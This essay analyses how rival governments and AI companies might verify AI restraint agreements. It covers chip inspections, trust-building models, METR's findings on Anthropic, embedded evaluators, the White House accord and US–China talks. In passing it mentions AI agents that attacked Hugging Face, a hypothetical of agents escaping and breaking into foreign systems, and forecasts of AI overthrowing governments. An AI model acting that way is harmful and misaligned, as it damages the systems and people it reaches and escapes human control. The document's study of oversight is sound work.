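Even a side that catches a breach may not want to say so. Coe and Vaynman mention work by Carnegie and Carson on how publishing evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect. A government that accuses a rival of hiding chips may have to reveal how it found them. This weakens the case for telling a rival everything a government thinks it has seen, at least when the rival may be an opportunist.

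### Ways to check

No international agreement yet limits AI training, so none of the methods below has been tested in this field against someone determined to cheat. Some have a track record in other fields.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspections of factories and stock | New chips that go missing or that factories do not report | Chips sold before the registry began | Similar accounting for nuclear material |
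| Power records and satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what the chips do | Long used in arms control |
| Inspectors in data centres | Forbidden training on declared chips | Hidden sites, and ideas developed elsewhere | Used for nuclear plants, new for AI training |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Older chips, and chips whose owner has defeated the mechanism | Still under development |
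| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects, including research on algorithms | Small or loyal teams | Exposed hidden weapons programmes, often late |
| Intelligence services | Plans, hidden sites and sometimes methods | Whatever the rival hides well | Missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 |

Factory inspections look the most practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates their feasibility as high and estimates that they would take less than a year to set up. Inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees could establish how many chips a factory makes and where they go.

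Mechanisms built into chips would reveal more about how a company uses the chips, with fewer visits. Scher and colleagues propose developing tamper-resistant versions but starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. The mechanisms would also need checking, which international inspectors could do by examining the chip's design and testing a random sample of finished chips. If 1 percent of chips lacked the mechanism, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But if the inspectors overlooked a flaw in the design, every chip in the sample would pass.

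Whistleblowers can report information that counting chips would not reveal. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given month, independently of the others. A project with 200 people has a 91 percent chance of being reported within a year, and a project with 10 people has an 11 percent chance. Real employees' decisions are not so independent, since a team chosen for loyalty may keep silent together. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company can also run a secret project with fewer people who might talk.

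Defectors also tend to come forward when it suits them. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled after a family quarrel. An AI agreement could rely less on luck by protecting and rewarding people who report a breach, and by giving inspectors the right to interview staff in private. Outside evaluators working inside a company could also help, but rivals would learn only what the evaluators were free to publish.

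### Limiting only what rivals can see

Rivals could avoid the hardest problems by limiting only chips and large training runs. The naval treaties of the 1920s and the test ban of 1963 were also partial limits, but nuclear testing continued underground after 1963.

A cap on chips would push AI companies toward better algorithms. Suppose two companies keep to the same cap, but one doubles the effective computing power it gets from each chip every year and the other, with more AI systems working on research, quadruples it. After two years the second has four times the effective computing power of the first, and neither has broken the agreement. A side that fears this will distrust its rival even if the rival has complied perfectly.

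The cap would still restrain some of the hidden work, because researchers have to train models to find out whether a new method works. How much it would slow them depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and outsiders would find that hard to judge.

A loose cap is also easier to enforce than a tight one. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less if everyone already has a hundred. The same holds for training runs. The cheater's 1,600 hidden chips would need about 19 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching it in ten weeks would take 160,000 chips, which would be worth about $5 billion at 2025 prices, draw about 224 megawatts, and be very hard to hide.

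But a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP may stop very little, and each tenfold cut makes the hidden chips more dangerous. The same 1,600 chips would break a cap of 10²⁶ in about two years, a cap of 10²⁵ in ten weeks and a cap of 10²⁴ in one week. Rivals who lower a cap in stages therefore need to get better at finding hidden chips before each cut, and they cannot judge whether they have improved from a clean record under the old cap.

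## Whether trust can grow as fast as AI capabilities

An initiator that catches only one breach in ten needs seven clean steps to raise its belief in its rival from 0.6 to the threshold of 0.75. AI keeps improving in the meantime, so a level of trust that would have been enough at the first step may be too low by the seventh.

Seven steps of three months each take 21 months, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold in that time. If each step takes one month, it grows only about 3.4-fold over the seven steps.

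### What doubles every four months

The four-month figure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent models have improved faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, and reports that an update on 20 November found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

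The doubling time is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error of that size would put growth over 21 months between 27-fold and 57-fold. The horizons themselves are less reliable, partly because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest.

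Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A 38-fold increase in task length therefore does not make a model 38 times as capable or 38 times as dangerous. The doubling time shows how quickly task length grows while rivals are still checking each other, but the danger could grow faster or more slowly than task length.

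### How long a step takes

Three months is a realistic length for a step that includes a serious check. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November. The work took 11 weeks even though it covered only one question at one company that wanted the check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two new models in roughly the same period.

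The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rival that relied on METR learned this almost four months late, a delay of nearly one doubling period.

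Governments are usually slower. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on American and Chinese cooperation, starts from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and non-binding, and the essay warns that it could remain a one-off. The essay also argues for hurrying because perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries now hold the most advanced models and chips, and a rule will be harder to enforce once commercial networks have spread the technology further.

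### Is progress speeding up?

A fixed schedule gets riskier if AI progress accelerates. If the pace doubled, as much progress would happen during a three-month step as used to happen during a six-month one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-informed outside estimate of how fast AI capabilities are growing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but was not confident about that.

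Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae also reports METR's caveats that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The speed-up is only 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with competitors.

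In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such measures exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

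OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), lies somewhere in between. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, though people remained central to the work.

Naam's objection is strong against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI. It is a weaker reason for rivals to relax, because even the lower figures show AI getting better at research within a few months. A rival deciding how long a step can safely last has no good evidence that progress is slowing.

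### A condition for trust to catch up

A hypothetical example shows when trust can keep pace with AI capabilities. It expresses belief as odds, the chance that the rival is trustworthy divided by the chance that it is an opportunist. A belief of 0.6 is odds of 1.5, and the threshold of 0.75 is odds of 3. In general, the odds needed for restraint equal L/G.

As before, h is the chance that a breach goes undetected. If opportunists breach at every step, each step with no detected breach multiplies the odds that a party is not an opportunist by 1/h.

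Suppose that L/G grows by a factor g at every step, because falling behind becomes more damaging as AI improves. After n clean steps the initiator has odds of 1.5/hⁿ and needs odds of 3gⁿ. An initiator that starts below the threshold can catch up only if its odds grow faster than the odds it needs, so 1/h must be greater than g, or equivalently, h × g must be below 1.

| Clean steps | Belief, h = 0.5 | Threshold, g = 1.5 | Belief, h = 0.9 | Threshold, g = 1.2 |
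|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With h at 0.5 and g at 1.5, their product is 0.75 and trust catches up at the third step. With h at 0.9 and g at 1.2, the product is 1.08 and trust never catches up, even though the stakes grow more slowly. In the second case, the initiator's trust reaches the 0.75 it originally needed after seven clean steps, but by then it needs 0.91.

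Even an initiator that starts with enough trust can end up with too little this way. At a belief of 0.8, it would accept full restraint today. If h is 0.9 and g is 1.2, its belief rises to about 0.86 after four clean steps, but that is just below the new threshold, so it is no longer willing to hold back.

Nobody has measured g. If L/G doubled whenever task length did, g would be about 1.68 for a three-month step, and the initiator would have to catch more than 40 percent of breaches at each step. If L/G doubled only once a year, catching 16 percent would be enough.

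Shorter steps help less than comparing 38-fold with 3.4-fold growth suggests. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching a breach in any month, and L/G grows by 5 percent a month. Over three months, h is 0.73 and g is 1.16, and their product is the same as for three one-month steps. Shortening the steps limits how much the initiator risks on each one, but it builds trust faster only if a one-month check reveals nearly as much as a three-month check.

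All this generously assumes that trustworthy rivals never appear to cheat, that intentions never change, and that every step gives inspectors a fresh chance. The most doubtful assumption is that opportunists breach at every step, since a patient one can wait. If opportunists breach at only one step in five, inspectors who catch half of all breaches will expose only a tenth of the opportunists at each step. The effective h is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, and with g at 1.5, trust falls further behind with each step.

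### When one side expects a last round

Patient opportunists are most dangerous when they expect the exchange to end. Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the dealings will continue. A side that expects to gain a lead its rival could never overturn expects no later punishment for breaking its promises.

Suppose two opportunists exchange restraint, and each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last for some outside reason. Continued restraint is worth 1 per round to each, or 10 on average over the whole exchange. A side that races gains 2 once, after which its rival races too. Both therefore hold back.

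If the prize for racing grows by half at each step, it rises from 2 at the first step to about 10.1 at the fifth, where it first exceeds the value of continuing. A rival that foresees this will race at the fifth step, so neither side gains by holding back at the fourth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the prospect of the larger prize prevents cooperation from the start.

The argument holds only if both sides know roughly when the prize will become too large. If each thinks the other may be trustworthy, or if nobody knows which step will be the last, opportunists still have a reason to behave well for a while. Forecasts can weaken that reason by making the end seem close and certain.

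Some forecasts moved much earlier after METR's findings on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Rivals who exchange steps every quarter would have time for about twelve fewer steps before that date.

An AI that outperforms researchers does not by itself provide a decisive lead. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he previously did, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, and calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the prediction that an AI could overthrow a government within six months as an outlier.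 Patell and Guest cite an analysis that judges a decisive lead unlikely even for a country that had powerful AI to itself. But a government that believes the most alarming forecast has a reason to stop cooperating now, even if the forecast is wrong.

### Gains that grow with the danger

Trust becomes harder only when L grows faster than G. If both double, g is 1, and any inspection that catches some breaches will eventually be enough. If L grows by 50 percent at each step and G by 30 percent, g is about 1.15, and the initiator has to catch about 13 percent of breaches.

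G may grow as the potential damage from AI accidents grows, because both sides gain more by avoiding a worse accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but a side that races would share in those cures, so they add nothing to G. The skills that make an accident worse would also make a hostile rival more dangerous, which raises L. The evidence from 2026 does not show whether G or L grows faster.

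### Incidents that change what rivals want

A serious incident can quickly raise trust as much as many clean steps would. Suppose such an incident turns half of all opportunists into trustworthy actors. The initiator's belief that the other side is trustworthy then jumps from 0.6 to 0.8, about as much as it would gain from ten clean steps with an h of 0.9.

Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He says the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration itself changed his mind. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and grew faster after the attack.

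ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was at Anthropic finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed. A trustworthy company that was afraid to hold back alone would behave this way, but so would an opportunist, so a rival would want more evidence before it changed its own plans. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, both opposed the slowdown.

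### Faster checks

AI could also help inspectors, which would lower h as the stakes rise. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when researchers asked them to monitor training runs. But those researchers wanted the agents to succeed, whereas an inspector's agents would be monitoring a company that might be hiding something, perhaps with the help of equally good AI.

Judgment is harder to automate. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. For now, AI seems better suited to sifting inspectors' data than to deciding what they should look for.

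Keeping inspectors on site may save more time than automating their work. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff the kind of access employees have. A team that already knows the company should need less than 11 weeks for its next check. But the company could still redact what the team learned. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's first study by arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A check that sped up the rival would raise g while lowering h.

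### Buying more rounds

A slowdown gives trust more time to grow and makes the stakes grow more slowly. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. He wants the time for AI safety research, but it would also allow four to eight more quarterly trust-building steps.

Whether that is enough depends on the inspections. In the example with g at 1.2 and a starting belief of 0.6, a slowdown that halves the rate at which the stakes grow would lower g to about 1.1.

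| Breaches caught at each step | Quarterly steps needed at the old pace | Quarterly steps needed after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | Trust never catches up | 49 |
| One in six | Trust never catches up | 8 |
| One in four | 7 | 4 |

If inspectors catch one breach in six, a two-year slowdown could turn failure into success, but the rivals would need more than 12 years if inspectors catch one in ten.

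The difficulty is that the slowdown has to begin before the trust exists. A company can start alone with a delay it can tolerate, but Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, which is only half of one quarterly step.

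## Reciprocal steps by AI companies and governments

Anthropic's six-week delay was one move in a longer exchange among AI companies, which began with promises in September 2026 and was still going on in December. That same autumn, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI safety and warn each other of accidents. Osgood's rules suggest judging both exchanges by whether a side announced its step and carried it out, whether rivals could check it, and whether they reciprocated and a larger step followed.

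### Two pledges in one day

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can press for restraint, but only the companies can carry it out. Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" in his essay of 12 September and proposed three steps.

Each leading company would first give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

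Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In June it had suggested a much larger idea, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes that idea as requiring the leading laboratories to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The September pledge was smaller but unconditional, which is closer to what Osgood advised. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same access that day.

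Both promises were about access, and neither required a company to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Embedded evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but a company can host them and still train as fast as it can. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn found that the company was speeding up.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, with the work to be led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with a laboratory they assess. Even if Faculty's reports are honest, a rival has reason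 to give less weight to favorable findings from an evaluator with this much business at stake.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is one page long and not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

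Because the six companies signed together, none had to go first. The accord also brought in companies that had made no pledge in Amodei's exchange with Altman. But it commits them to less than Amodei's first step did, since an outside auditor need not have anything like an employee's access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

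A weak joint promise can also make it easier to retreat from a stronger one. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi praises the choice of assessors but argues their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Zvi reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

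The administration met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders should soon be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the controls work. None of the dates concerns how fast a company trains its models.

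### What evaluators may see and publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

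Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and removed only confidential information.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the original pledge. METR's team of six has office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing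 what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

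An evaluator's right to disclose a refusal or question a redaction has some value to rivals, who may notice if a company keeps hiding the same subject. But the hidden material could be what rivals need to judge how fast the company is advancing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of information the company may withhold for commercial reasons. An evaluator may therefore find it easier to tell the public that a model is dangerous than to say how fast the company is developing the next one.

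In the second half of November, OpenAI took a step that bears more directly on the speed of development. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same data and proposed using it to pace development. It would be easy to tell whether they had reciprocated. But pretraining is only one source of progress, and a company could show slow gains there while its models improved quickly through reinforcement learning. Rivals would also need an evaluator to confirm the figures. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could become something like the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

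### From access to delay

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) shifts his focus from access to speed. He proposes that AI legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and the general pace of the field. Under the speed limit, a new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

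Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its six-week training delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic followed a small step with a larger and riskier one, as Osgood recommended. However, he would have raised the risk only as rivals reciprocated, and Anthropic went ahead even though OpenAI's response on evaluators had been late and incomplete.

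Rivals can hardly check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its public share sale, which says the company "recently" chose to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. But a line among the risk factors is a poor way to invite rivals to reciprocate, and they did not get a clear invitation until the delay was already under way.

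Customers saw no slowdown in new models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, and Google released four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI also released new versions of its Astra and Sol models. These releases are weak evidence of how companies responded to Amodei, because they probably did most of the work earlier. A delay in pretraining that began in November would show up in models released in 2027.

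### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that at the summit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

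Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These alerts could prevent the kind of misreading that Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese systems, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

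Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

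The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is less precise. Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision, while his second covers only major actions. A system that shoots down incoming missiles without an officer's approval might therefore violate the first but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

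A clearer rule would also be hard to check. A rival can observe a strike but cannot tell whether an officer weighed the machine's advice or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Neither government has offered to slow AI development as part of this exchange. In the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary says of the AI race, "We must stay ahead," and treats human control of weapons as a separate matter. Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In his reported remarks, Xi discussed security and control but made no offer about the pace of development.

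In the same weeks, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including access through data centres in other countries. Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of such chips to China, though it has licensed some, including Nvidia's H200. If these limits slow Chinese developers, Washington cannot infer from the delay whether China is willing to hold back, because China did not choose to slow down.

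| Step | Announced | Carried out by early December 2026 | What rivals can check | Answered in kind | Larger step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | 12 September | Largely, with METR | Published findings, after redactions | Partly, by OpenAI | Training delay |
| White House accord | 29 September | First deadline is 31 December | Whether auditors and committees exist | Six companies signed together | Deadlines, but no limit on pace |
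| Anthropic's training delay | October in the prospectus, 30 November in the essay | Under way, by its own account | Very little | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| US–China incident channel | September | Agreed | Whether the other side reports an incident it can see | Joint step | Shenzhen understanding |
| Human control of military AI | 20 November, by Bessent | Unknown | Almost nothing | Joint step, described differently | None yet |

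### Self-interest and the share price

Critics already doubted Amodei's motives before the September essay. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The company's share offering strengthened such doubts. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay appeared. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that the price had dipped below the initial $83 the week before the announcement and rose by about 8 percent in early trading after it.

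Some of that rise may have been unrelated to the essay, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. But if investors do reward announced restraint, an opportunist would announce it too, so the announcement reveals little about a company's character. A delay still holds back the model, though, even if it pleases investors. Supporters can also point to a larger sacrifice, since Amodei says that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

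Amodei relies on rivals' self-interest to get them to reciprocate. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this method but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in. The method is also more likely to spread practices that applicants can see, such as hosting evaluators, than a slowdown hidden in a training schedule.

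### Cartels and small steps

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that regulating frontier laboratories would let large companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks Amodei gives too little thought to who would control the regulators. The second objection has some merit, because an agency that could keep extending a waiting period would have great power over the companies it regulated.

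The cartel charge fits some proposals better than others. Competitors that privately agree to slow down could protect their profits as well as the public, and Amodei accepts that such coordination needs government support. But a waiting period that applies only to frontier models would mainly restrict the companies already at the frontier. Amodei also opposes using AI legislation to weaken existing liability for harm, a protection that a cartel would probably want. Audits and risk reports could still burden a newcomer more than Google.

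The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the opposite complaint, that the steps are far too small. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when he wants the car to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

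Häggström illustrates how little the wait would do by assuming that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while the new one waits. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment. GRIT allows for a small first step, but only if larger ones follow soon, and Anthropic has not set a date for one.

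### The view from Beijing

A Chinese official could read the same proposals as a way to preserve America's lead. In his first essay, Amodei says pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. In his second, he calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills on the subject. The new chip limits make the official's reading more plausible.

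Supporters can reply that Anthropic's delay takes time away from an American company. Amodei puts the lead of American developers over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept working, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He and Zvi both think the lead is large enough to allow such caution. But the delay would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials believed in it, and they are even less able to check Anthropic's training schedule than its American rivals are.
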